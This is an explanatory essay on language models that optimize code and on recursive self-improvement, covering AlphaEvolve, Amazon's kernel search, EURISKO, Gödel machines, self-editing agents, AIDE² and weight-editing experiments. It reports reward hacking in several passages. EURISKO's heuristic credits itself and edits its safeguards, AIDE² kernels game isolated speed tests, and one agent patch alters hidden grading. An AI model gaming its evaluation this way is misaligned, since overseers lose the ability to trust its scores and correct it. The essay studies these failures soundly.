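Suppose a program reports the total of the last 1,000 rainfall readings each time a new one arrives. A simple version adds up all 1,000 numbers every time. A programmer would instead keep a running total, adding the new reading and subtracting the one that drops out, which takes two operations. Randomly deleting and copying code is very unlikely to produce that version, and a compiler would have to recognize what the loop is for to produce it. A language model has learned from a lot of code in which people solved the same problem.

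Sometimes a compiler lacks the information to prove that an optimization is safe. If a function adds two arrays and writes the result to a third, the compiler has to allow for overlap between them, because a write could then change a number that the function has yet to read. If the rest of the program never passes overlapping arrays, the processor could safely handle several numbers at once, but the evidence that they never overlap may be in a comment, a test or another file.

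Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?*, tested five models on 120 C and C++ programs with such opportunities. They wrote 100 of the programs for the test and took the other 20 from scientific-computing projects. Each program had a hidden reference solution at least 5% faster than the fastest version the compiler produced with -O3, link-time optimization or profile-guided optimization. The models saw the program and related material, such as tests and documentation, and had to answer without compiling or timing anything.

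| Model | Correct answers | Correct and at least 5% faster | Programs sped up in at least one of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.8% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.3% | 63.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 41.7% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 7.7% | 5.0% | 20.8% |

All five models had the same prompt, so a better model makes a better improver even if nothing else in the system changes.

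The speedups were much smaller on real code. Among correct answers, the median speedup ranged from 1.95 to 7.29 times on the purpose-written programs, depending on the model, but from 1.04 to 1.29 times on the 20 real ones. Jiang and colleagues included only programs they already knew how to speed up, so the success rates don't show how often ordinary software can be sped up.

### AlphaEvolve and 1% of Gemini's training time

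Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a search much like genetic improvement, except that Gemini, Google's family of language models, writes the edits. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the steps. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and the model proposes changes. AlphaEvolve then compiles and scores the new programs and adds only the best correct ones to the database. To keep the database from filling up with near-copies of one program, it can evolve several separate populations or consider features such as program length when choosing what to keep.

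In the best-known result, AlphaEvolve improved a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. It found a better way to divide large multiplications into smaller ones, which made the kernel 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law connects the two figures. If p is the kernel's share of the training time and s its speedup, the saving is

p × (1 − 1/s).

With s = 1.23, the bracket is 0.187, so a saving of 0.01 gives p ≈ 0.053. The kernel took about 5% of the training time, and even if it had taken no time at all, training would have been only about 5% shorter. (The 1% is probably rounded, so the share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.)

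AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so speeding up Gemini's training is an indirect form of self-optimization, but the feedback is weak. Google could use the saved time to train the next Gemini for 1% longer, but the loop would sustain itself only if that extra training enabled AlphaEvolve to find a further 1% saving that the old version would have missed. Google DeepMind did not report measuring such an effect. The saving in labour may matter more to the pace of research, since optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

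AlphaEvolve also found a new method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. The new one needs 48, only 2% fewer than Strassen's. AlphaEvolve improved another program that searches for multiplication methods, making 15 successive edits to it, and the edited program found the new method.

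By May 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, which had previously taken months. Changes to Spanner, Google's distributed database, reduced the extra data it writes to storage for each request by 20%. Ideas for new compiler optimizations reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. That is far more than the 0.1% that Souper's rules saved on the Windows kernel, but Google doesn't name the software or the baseline. *AlphaEvolve* gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

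Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) report that the payments company Klarna doubled the throughput of one of its largest training pipelines after the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. They also report that JetBrains, which makes programming tools, sped up its software by 15–20%, with its engineers still in charge of the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. Google chose these examples to advertise a product, and it doesn't say how many customers gained little.

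### A model with and without feedback

Even a strong model often fails to write a working kernel on the first attempt. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the search loop helps, testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 kernel problems for Google's TPU, an AI chip. In the simplest setup, the model made 100 separate attempts at each problem without seeing the results. In the others, it received compiler errors, test results and timings after each round.

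| Method | Problems with a correct kernel | Average speedup over the standard compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 attempts without feedback | 10 of 50 | 1.08× |
| One search of five rounds | 48 of 50 | 1.39× |
| Best of five such searches | 50 of 50 | 1.62× |
| Search that repeatedly keeps the fastest three | 50 of 50 | 1.48× |

The averages are geometric means, which give less weight to a few huge speedups. Any slowdown counts as 1.0. A round takes more work than an attempt, so 25 rounds and 100 attempts aren't equal budgets. Even so, without feedback the model found no correct kernel for 40 of the 50 problems.

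The last method in the table made its choices after every two rounds and stopped improving at the third stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that it sometimes discarded ambitious changes before the model had time to make them work. The separate searches each ran for five uninterrupted rounds, so they didn't have this problem.

### Four loops and an archive

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger search. Their system, built at Amazon, writes kernels for NVIDIA's B200 graphics processor. They ran it on SOL-ExecBench, a public NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems drawn from 124 AI models. For each problem, the search starts from a definition in PyTorch, a library for writing AI programs, with no example kernel. However, the model, Claude Opus 5.5, was trained on public code, and the agents can use the internet.

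The system consists of four nested loops, from fastest to slowest:

1. A "child" agent takes one kernel and one instruction, such as a part to redesign. It edits, compiles and times the kernel, while checks outside the model decide whether the answers are right.
2. A controller, also a language model, reads the results so far and chooses a kernel to build on or asks for a new design. It then writes the next child's instruction.
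3. Other agents monitor the system and repair faults in the harness. People approve the repairs, which take effect when the agents restart.
4. People choose which kernels to submit to the public leaderboard. They also decide how many agents work on each problem.

The agents have no lasting memory. Each problem has an archive, a database of every correct kernel with its timings and the kernel it came from. Agents can read the archive, but only the evaluation process can add to it. After a restart, the controller rereads the archive and continues. At its peak, the system ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once.

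The archive also keeps slow kernels, in case one is a better starting point than the current leader. In one problem, the best line of kernels had reached 9.71 times the baseline's speed when the controller started a complete rewrite of one part. The first attempt ran at only 1.52 times the baseline, so a search that always discarded the slower version would have dropped it. The next child addressed a shortage of registers and reached 7.10 times. A third child moved the new part into the fastest kernel at the time, raising that kernel's speed from 12.93 to 13.97 times the baseline. Its descendants eventually reached 27.36 times.

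The detour through the slow kernel may have mattered less than that history suggests. Most of the search effort went into its descendants, yet the best kernel outside that line still reached a speedup of 24.87 times, only about 9% below the overall best. Building on slower kernels was fairly common, however. For 75 of the 235 problems, the path to the best kernel included a step that started from a kernel at least 10% slower than the fastest found by then.

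By 11 November 2026, the benchmark's site had marked a kernel correct for each of the 235 problems. Qu and colleagues published results for 209 of them. Those kernels ran on average 4.40 times as fast as NVIDIA's optimized PyTorch baseline, with a median of 3.78 times, and two were slower. On Amazon's machines, all 235 kernels ran on average 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's own compiler, partly because that compiler is a slower baseline and partly because the processors ran at a higher clock speed.

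### How quickly the gains shrank

Most of the improvement came near the start. The benchmark divides its problems into four groups, each with its own leaderboard, and in every group 73–85% of the rise in the average score came in the first 15% of the run's time. The fall in returns is steeper when counted by candidate kernels:

| Candidates, in order | Share of the total gain | Gain per 1% of candidates |
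|---|---|---|
| First 2% | 81% | 40.5% |
| Next 13% | 12% | 0.9% |
| Last 85% | 7% | 0.08% |

The average candidate in the first 2% produced nearly 500 times as much improvement as the average candidate in the last 85%. The count starts after the first correct kernel for each problem, so it excludes the initial step of getting a working program.

Part of this flattening comes from the score. Let b be the baseline's time, h the shortest time that the hardware allows and t the kernel's time. Then

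score = (b − h) / ((t − h) + (b − h)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the hardware bound scores 1. Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the bound is 1 millisecond. Doubling the speed three times raises the score from 0.50 to 0.69, then 0.86, then 0.97, so each doubling adds fewer points than the last. This effect is stronger when the bound is further away, but it is still much too small to explain a 500-fold difference.

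The gains also slowed when measured as speedup instead of score. The kernel that reached a speedup of 27.36 times was at 13.97 times after 3% of the run, 25.42 after 36% and 27.36 after 96%. Its speed nearly doubled after the 3% point, but rose only about 8% between 36% and 96%.

The order of the work also affects the curve. Many candidates went to hard problems with little room left for improvement, and late in the run people assigned more agents to problems where their kernels were just behind the leader's. A small gain could win first place on those problems, even if the same effort elsewhere would have saved more time. The curve shows how many candidates the gains took in this run, so we can't use it to predict exactly what another thousand would bring on a particular problem.

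### Room below the hardware bound

The search slowed down well before it reached the processor's limit. The benchmark's own estimates of the fastest possible kernels leave a large gap in all three groups with published speedups:

| Problems | Speedup achieved | Speedup at the hardware bound | Further speedup to reach the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 single operations | 4.04× | about 10× | about 2.5× |
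| 82 combined operations | 3.62× | about 10× | about 2.8× |
| 33 low-precision problems | 9.19× | about 38× | about 4.1× |

The low-precision kernels have the highest average score, 0.91 out of 1, but also the largest gap to the bound. A curve of their scores would look close to its maximum even though the average kernel still took about four times as long as the bound.

The bound assumes that the processor works at its full rate throughout, which a real kernel may never achieve. But at least some improvement is possible, because Amazon's kernels led the public rankings for 89 of the 209 problems and other teams had published better kernels for the remaining 120.

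### More measurements from the same processors

Qu and colleagues concluded that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limited the size of the search. More agents would mostly have lengthened the queue for graphics processors. Early in the run, about five requests were waiting for each processor, yet the processors were busy only about 13% of the time. To keep timings accurate, each request locked a processor so that nothing else could run on it, but the lock also covered work that didn't need the processor, such as compiling the kernel and waiting 12–15 seconds for a command shell to start.

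One restart moved compilation outside the lock, made the shell start almost instantly and made detailed profiling optional. The system then evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates an hour on the same processors. Other changes took effect at the same time, so the change to the lock may not account for the whole increase. The team hasn't tested the limit directly by varying the number of agents.

This change improved the search system itself and directly benefited the search. The gain was limited because it came from using idle processors. If each candidate needed the same processing time, raising processor use from 13% to 100% could have increased the rate of processing candidates by at most about 7.7 times.

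An earlier experiment suggests how much extra measurements help. It compared the language-model controller with a fixed formula for choosing which kernel to build on, using 38 problems. Each had 24 hours. The controller found the faster kernel for 35 problems, and its kernels were about 14% faster on average. It had also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, mainly because the formula left some agents idle. When both had made the same number of attempts, the controller did better on only 15 problems. If the extra attempts explain the whole advantage, making 2.4 times as many produced kernels that were about 14% faster.

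Faster tests could also help when the number of measurements is limited. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use language models to write quick, approximate evaluators alongside the programs they are trying to improve. The search uses the approximate scores only to choose which programs to test first, and it builds on a program only after that program passes a real measurement.

### Gains on code that experts have tuned

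Speedups over a compiler's output can overstate how much a system would help someone who already uses expert code. Hong (2026), in *We pointed our automatic agent builder at TPU docs*, reports speedups of up to 4.37 times on ordinary TPU programs but only up to 1.41 times on kernels that Google uses in production. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference, with a speedup of up to 7.85 times on one ordinary program but about 1.09 times on a hand-written kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. GEVO's gain was also much larger on the early version of ADEPT than on the expert's version.

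Automated kernels were about as fast as expert ones on average, but the gap varied widely between problems. Eight of the problems in *MaxKernel* had hand-tuned kernels, which averaged 2.43 times the speed of the compiler's versions. The best automated kernels averaged 2.69 times, although the paper's introduction gives lower figures for both, 2.02 and 2.32. The automated kernels were faster on four problems, slower on three and tied on one. On one attention problem, the system achieved a speedup of 6.74 times, compared with the expert's 2.41. On another, it achieved only 1.42 times, compared with 4.65. The second result is further evidence that a search can stall far from the fastest possible code, since a kernel more than three times as fast already existed.

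Qu and colleagues plan to put their kernels into software that runs AI models for users. They expect a smaller speedup there than on the benchmark, because that software already uses tuned kernels.

### Whole code bases

In a kernel problem, the model is given the code to speed up, but in a large project it must first find the slow part. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing models with people on this kind of work. Its 498 tasks come from nine widely used libraries, written mostly in Python. Each task pairs a slow workload with an expert's change that made it significantly faster, and tests cover the code that the expert changed. The expert's speedup is a demanding standard, but an agent might beat it by finding a better method. The tasks have the same bias as Jiang and colleagues' programs, because somebody had already found a worthwhile speedup in every one.

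Google's ECO system, which Lin, Maas and colleagues describe in *ECO* (presented in July 2026), searches for slow code across the company's data centres. It first uses profiles from running machines to find code that consumes a lot of processor time, because asking a model to examine every line would be expensive and would give reviewers too many poor suggestions. It then looks there for code resembling known inefficiencies, and a language model writes the change. Each change goes through automated tests and a review by a model before release, and ECO monitors its effect afterwards.

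*ECO* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, reports that the known inefficiencies come from more than 55,000 past edits that improved performance at Google. Searching by similarity catches cases that fixed rules miss. For example, one check in Clang-Tidy, a tool that flags problems in C++ code, recognizes an inefficient loop only if its body is a single statement.

ECO has made over 6,400 changes to Google's production code, and Lin and colleagues estimate that these save several hundred thousand processor cores, after adjusting for differences between machines. The changes cover about 25,000 lines, an average of four lines each, and only 0.5% of them caused a rollback to an earlier version of the code. Small edits can add up in these data centres because running time is spread thinly over many functions, as the profiling engineer pointed out in the debate about optimizing compilers. But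 ECO mostly repeats improvements that people have already made elsewhere. Once it has fixed the existing cases of a known inefficiency, it needs either new code with the same fault or a new kind of improvement to look for.

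## What happens when a program rewrites the program that does the improving?

Programs that rewrite their own improver usually get better for a while at the tasks used to score them, then improve more slowly or stop improving. Few experiments have tested whether they also get better at making improvements, and the results are mixed. AlphaEvolve and Amazon's kernel search mostly changed other programs, while the systems in this section also edit the rules, prompts and search code that produce the next change. The oldest well-known example is more than forty years old.

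### EURISKO's rules about rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built EURISKO after his earlier program, AM, stalled. AM explored mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, that Lenat had written. It began with sets and lists and progressed to numbers and primes. But its heuristics never changed, and they suited the new concepts less and less well. EURISKO could also invent and revise heuristics.

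EURISKO stored each heuristic as a record, with separate entries for when the rule applied, what it did and how much it was worth. One rule could therefore operate on another. For example, one rule proposed narrower versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. The rule was itself only occasionally useful, so EURISKO could apply it to its own record and produce a more specialized rule for specializing things.

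EURISKO's best-known success was in the war game Traveller. Players in a 1981 tournament designed fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget, under long, complicated rules. EURISKO tested designs in simulated battles and used the results to revise both the ships and its heuristics for designing them. It settled on many small, slow, heavily armoured ships, and Lenat won the tournament with them. He won again in 1982 under changed rules. In chip design, EURISKO worked on three-dimensional circuits, which people had barely explored, and found a compact cell that computed two logical functions at once.

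Lenat did part of the improving himself. In a 1983 paper on EURISKO, he wrote that after every 12 hours or so of machine time he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the first Traveller win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Nobody ran EURISKO without him for comparison.

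The same paper describes an early case of reward hacking. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created soon had almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat couldn't see why. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Ordinary safeguards didn't help because the heuristics could edit any code in the system, including the safeguards. Lenat eventually stopped them from editing a small part of the program. Most later systems protect their evaluators in the same way.

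EURISKO also slowed down in the end. Lenat and John Seely Brown gave one explanation in a 1984 paper, *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM made new concepts by changing short definitions in the programming language Lisp. One of these said that two lists are equal if

their first items are equal, and the rest of the two lists are equal.

If a program deletes the condition about the first items, the definition matches any two lists of the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Small changes to short Lisp definitions often produced something meaningful because Lisp's basic operations are close to mathematical ones. A heuristic took far more code, so a random change nearly always broke it. Splitting heuristics into many short entries made useful changes common again, until EURISKO's ideas outgrew those entries too.

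Lenat later gave another explanation. Writing with Edward Feigenbaum, he said that EURISKO was ultimately limited by its lack of the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, not by computer time or the way it stored its rules. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand. Both explanations are plausible, but they are Lenat's own and he did not test them against each other. Under either explanation, the reinvestment factor k fell as EURISKO used up what Lenat had built into it.

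### Proof before every rewrite

Lenat's rules could change EURISKO for the worse, and he had to notice and undo the damage. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, avoids this by requiring a proof. It starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and the goal it is meant to pursue. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that

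expected score if it switches to the new program now > expected score if it keeps the current one.

The right-hand side includes anything the current program might gain by continuing to search, such as a better rewrite. So a proof shows that the rewrite is worth making immediately, not just that it is an improvement. The rewrite can change any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

A Gödel machine's proof requirement is much harder to meet than a superoptimizer's. Souper only has to prove that two short calculations give the same answer. A Gödel machine has to prove that a new program will do better in the future, which requires an accurate formal description of the world it will run in. Nobody has axioms from which to prove that a different prompt will help a language model fix more bugs. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem also sets a limit in principle, because some rewrites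 may be beneficial even though the machine's axioms can't prove that they are.

Later systems test a rewrite instead of requiring a proof. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute the change to such proofs being impractical, and Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes testing as more feasible. But a harmful rewrite can pass by luck, or because the tests missed the harm.

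### Coding agents that edit themselves

The Self-Taught Optimizer of 2023 rewrote its own source code using a language model. *Dalek* (2026) recounts that its average performance rose over several rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. The starting program was the same in both cases, so much of the ability to improve it came from the model, which the optimizer could not change.

In 2025, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison applied the idea to a complete coding agent, SICA. SICA started with basic file-editing tools, which it used to modify its own code. Its score on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 17% to 53%. The underlying models stayed fixed, so the whole gain came from changes to the harness. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats SICA as a step beyond systems like AlphaEvolve because the modified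 agent takes part in the next round of improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of agents instead of always editing the best one. It tends to pick a parent that scores well and has few descendants. The parent edits its own code, and the new agent joins the archive if it still works. The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%, again with a fixed model. As in Amazon's kernel search, the archive lets later agents build on versions that were not the best at the time.

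These systems assume that an agent that is better at fixing bugs is also better at improving its own code, since both involve programming. But Chen and colleagues point to evidence that an agent's own score can diverge from the scores of the agents it produces.

For this reason, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, published later in 2025, chooses parents by their descendants' results. Suppose agents A and B have each produced three new agents, and every agent has attempted ten tasks.

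| | Own tasks solved | Solved by its descendants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 7 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 19 of 40 |
| Agent B | 5 of 10 | 21 of 30 | 26 of 40 |

A rule based on the agent's own score favours A, while the Huxley machine favours B. It chooses partly at random, so families with few results can still be picked. The model stays fixed here too. The totals measure skill at improving only indirectly, because B's code may have been easier to improve.

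In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept this way of choosing parents but gave the parents more information. In the earlier machines, an agent typically reads the record of one failed task before editing itself. In the Mendel version, it may instead compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another family.

Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the comparison helps. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the harness, one of which is faulty. After one failure, any of the ten could be the cause, so an agent that picks one at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If the same fault caused a failure on a second task, and the two tasks share only three parts, the chance rises to one in three. The agent wastes fewer edits on parts that already work, although it is no better at editing.

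With a fixed open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Mendel machine's score rose from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. These exercises guided the search, and Chen and colleagues report that the finished harness gained much less on two benchmarks not used in the search, 10.0 points on one and 13.3 on the other. A harness from the Huxley machine, used for comparison, lost 3.4 points on the first.

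### What a fixed model leaves to improve

A harness can make better use of a model's abilities, but it can't easily make up for missing ones. Zhou (2026) tested this on text-based games in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*. One fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the games, rewrote its harness between rounds and also rewrote its strategy for rewriting the harness. The code that controlled this outermost step stayed fixed. The share of the game completed rose by 39 percentage points in BabyAI, 33 in Crafter, 25 in TextWorld and 15 in MiniHack.

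In NetHack, a much harder game, the new harnesses brought no improvement. Zhou attributes this to the model's limited ability and to poor feedback. If every version of a harness fails almost immediately, the scores don't show which is closest to working. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (*who evaluates the evaluator*, 2026) likewise observe that self-improving systems tend to improve for a while and then level off at a point set by the quality of the system and of the measurement.

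Rewriting the harness may also not be the best use of computation. Given the same feedback and amount of computation, a model could instead make more attempts at each task. According to *Dalek*, a 2026 comparison found that automatic harness rewriting did not consistently beat this simpler method and carried over poorly to new tasks. Evaluations should therefore compare an improver's final score with both its starting score and the score of a plain search that uses the same amount of computation.

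### AIDE² and its hidden grades

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI ran a more thorough experiment, which they published in September 2026. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to make better predictions or designing a faster method for a scheduling problem. It has two loops:

- In the inner loop, a research agent gets a program and a fixed amount of money. It edits the program repeatedly, sees a public score after each attempt and submits one version at the end.
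- In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and past results, then proposes a rewrite. The rewritten agent does the full set of tasks. If its average grade is higher than that of the best agent so far, it becomes the new version to edit.

The grade comes from private data that the research agent never sees, so an agent that fits its solutions too closely to the public scores gets a poor grade. Private grading made a difference, because about a quarter of the working rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current agent on the public scores. The budget covers both the language model and running the solutions, so an agent can't raise its grade just by spending more.

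The underlying models stayed fixed. The research agent used Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer loop used the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

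The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress, as a calculation by Chen and colleagues shows. Suppose that none of the 99 rewrites is better or worse than the original, and the grades differ only through independent random noise. Each new grade then has the same chance as every earlier one of being the highest so far. The first rewrite beats the original with probability 1/2, the second beats both with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is

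1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

Of two, four and seven, only seven is more than this. Noise can also raise the grade, because the best of 100 such grades is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above a typical one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 would produce the whole rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

The timing of the acceptances is better evidence that some of the improvement was real. Under pure noise, acceptances become rarer as the record gets harder to beat, and only about 1.6 of the expected 4.2 would come at step 20 or later, compared with five in the main run.

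### Results on new tasks

The strongest evidence comes from four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the human-built agent. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
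| Step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

ALE-Bench consists of long programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench consists of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench consists of tasks that involve changing research code. These three resemble the kinds of task that AIDE² used for grading, but the WeatherBench 2 task of improving a physics-based weather forecast does not.

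Both improved agents beat the starting agent on all four. Their lead over the human-built agent is less consistent. On FML-Bench, the difference of 0.3 points is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. On ALE-Bench, the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent, so it was a weak comparison there. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. The starting and human-built agents varied widely between runs, while the improved agents found nearly the same good solution every time.

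Most of the improvement came by step 47. The last two accepted rewrites clearly raised scores only on ALE-Bench, while scores on MLE-Bench and the weather task fell slightly. The starting agent also had some obvious faults. It always built on its highest-scoring attempt, and it put the full history of its work into its prompts, which grew until some exceeded the model's limit and ended the run early.

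The rewrites dealt with both faults. The step-85 agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history, which made them about 50 times smaller by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks. However, one added rule, meant to avoid solutions with a lucky score, never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs.

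Another change in the step-85 agent repaired the evaluation of one task, in which a single failed test case crashed the scoring script and spoiled the results of all the others. The patch makes the score more accurate, but any resulting increase in the grade is not an improvement in research ability. It also shows that the agents' code could affect how the hidden grading ran, even though the agents couldn't see the private data.

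The improvements to the harness also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 for each run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the improved harness, slightly more than the 1,796 that the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored in the original. On MLE-Bench, the new harness did not clearly change Fable 5's results. A harness that makes up for a model's weaknesses may help a better model less.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a kind of task that AIDE² hadn't used for grading. The agents wrote GPU kernels to run fast in an isolated test, and the researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel crashed there or kept less than half of its speedup. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

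The fall from 39% to 32% is encouraging because the grade did not directly reward it. But there were only 38 cases, so the difference is about three cases. The measure also counts legitimate kernels that happen to work poorly in a larger program. The result shows that the speedups became more dependable, whatever caused the earlier failures.

### The ignition test

The main run did not show that AIDE² had become a better improver, because the human-built agent, not the improved research agents, ran the outer loop throughout. This is not yet recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Srikanth and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a loop in which each round edits the agent accepted in an earlier one.

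They ran a separate experiment, which they call the ignition test, on the stricter question of whether the step-47 agent is a better improver than the human-built one. If it is, it should produce better agents when it drives the outer loop. Each agent drove the loop three times, starting from the step-47 research agent and proposing rewrites for 50 steps. This is the swap test that Chen and colleagues recommend, with the human-built agent as the earlier improver.

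The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. Grades varied between runs by far more than this 0.002 difference, so the test does not show which agent is better. The step-47 agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but three runs each are too few to rely on this difference. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

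One driver may be better even though the final grades are close. Both grades are near the 0.778 that the main run had reached, so the research agent may have had little room left to improve on these tasks. A difference between the drivers would be easier to see with a starting agent that had more obvious faults.

### Other tests of the improver

Few researchers have run a comparison this direct. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, up to October 2026, that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Researchers claimed in 26 of them that the improver had become better, but only four ran a swap test with equal budgets: the Self-Taught Optimizer, Sivia, MASS and MetaRSI.

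In the Self-Taught Optimizer, the later improver was better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In Sivia, a program learns how to update an agent's skills, and the learned version did better than the original on the same skill. A common alternative is to compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't. This shows whether changing the improver helps over the whole run, but the two runs soon have different programs to improve, so a later improver's success may come from an easier starting point.

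Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that rewrites it in one program, so a rewrite can change both. When its developers tested whether its skill at improving carried over to new tasks, they moved the two agents together. Chen and colleagues don't count this experiment as a swap test because the gain could have come from the task agent.

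### Models that change their own weights

All the language-model systems so far kept the model fixed. A model's abilities come mainly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so a loop that changes the weights could in principle get past the limit Zhou found.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, let a model, Qwen3.8-27B, edit its weights directly. It first answers 500 mathematics problems four times each. It can then read its own answers and inspect the numbers inside its layers as it produced them. The prompt suggests a method. Take the average of these numbers over the wrong answers, subtract the average over the right ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction d, which the model can partly remove from a layer's weights W:

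new W = W − α d dᵀ W,

where α sets how much to remove and dᵀ is d written as a row. The hope is that d represents something that contributes to mistakes.

In each round, eight separate sessions of the model write programs that each make one edit to it. Every edited model answers another 500 problems, which the sessions never see, and the best one replaces the current model if it scores higher. No ordinary training takes place. Over five rounds, accuracy on these problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, in steps of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. Each score is based on 2,000 answers, so the 0.10-point step is only two more right answers, which could easily be luck when the best of eight candidates is chosen.

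On 500 problems not used in the selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more right answers out of 2,000. The smaller gain suggests that selection inflated the other figure. Zhang and Li conclude that the editor improves together with the model, but they didn't compare the first and last versions as editors of the same model. In later rounds, the editor could also read records of earlier attempts, which might have helped an unchanged model just as much.

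A model can also change its own structure. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a small program and added it to itself as a new layer. The layer reads the model's internal numbers while the model runs. Accuracy on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%. This is a larger gain than Zhang and Li's, but the contests have only a few dozen problems in total. A higher contest score also doesn't show that the new model would be better at designing its next layer.

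MASS did test a changed model as an improver. It updates a model's weights by training it on work that the model has produced and judged itself. The new model was better than the old one at improving the same set of workflows. But other language models judged much of MASS's progress, and one of them had also written its practice tasks. Chen and colleagues note that MASS's results were flat on two benchmarks that checked answers by running the code.

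The clearest positive result comes from MetaRSI. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on programming and science questions. It can create training data, edit the harness or train the model's weights. One part of the system decides which of these to do next, and another revises the first part's instructions after each full round. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, does all of these jobs. The system cannot change the final tests or the rule for accepting a new version, much as EURISKO could not change the protected code that Lenat added.

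For the swap test, Tan and colleagues made two copies of a finished system and improved one with the original improver and the other with the revised one, using the same budget for each. According to Chen and colleagues, the original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. This is the result the ignition test was meant to detect, found here in a system whose weights can change.

One positive result doesn't show that the gains would keep growing. If the reinvestment factor k stays below 1, progress still stops, though a better improver raises the level it reaches. Only a series of swap tests could show whether each new improver beats the last by enough to keep the gains from shrinking.

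## Why is testing a change so often the limiting step?

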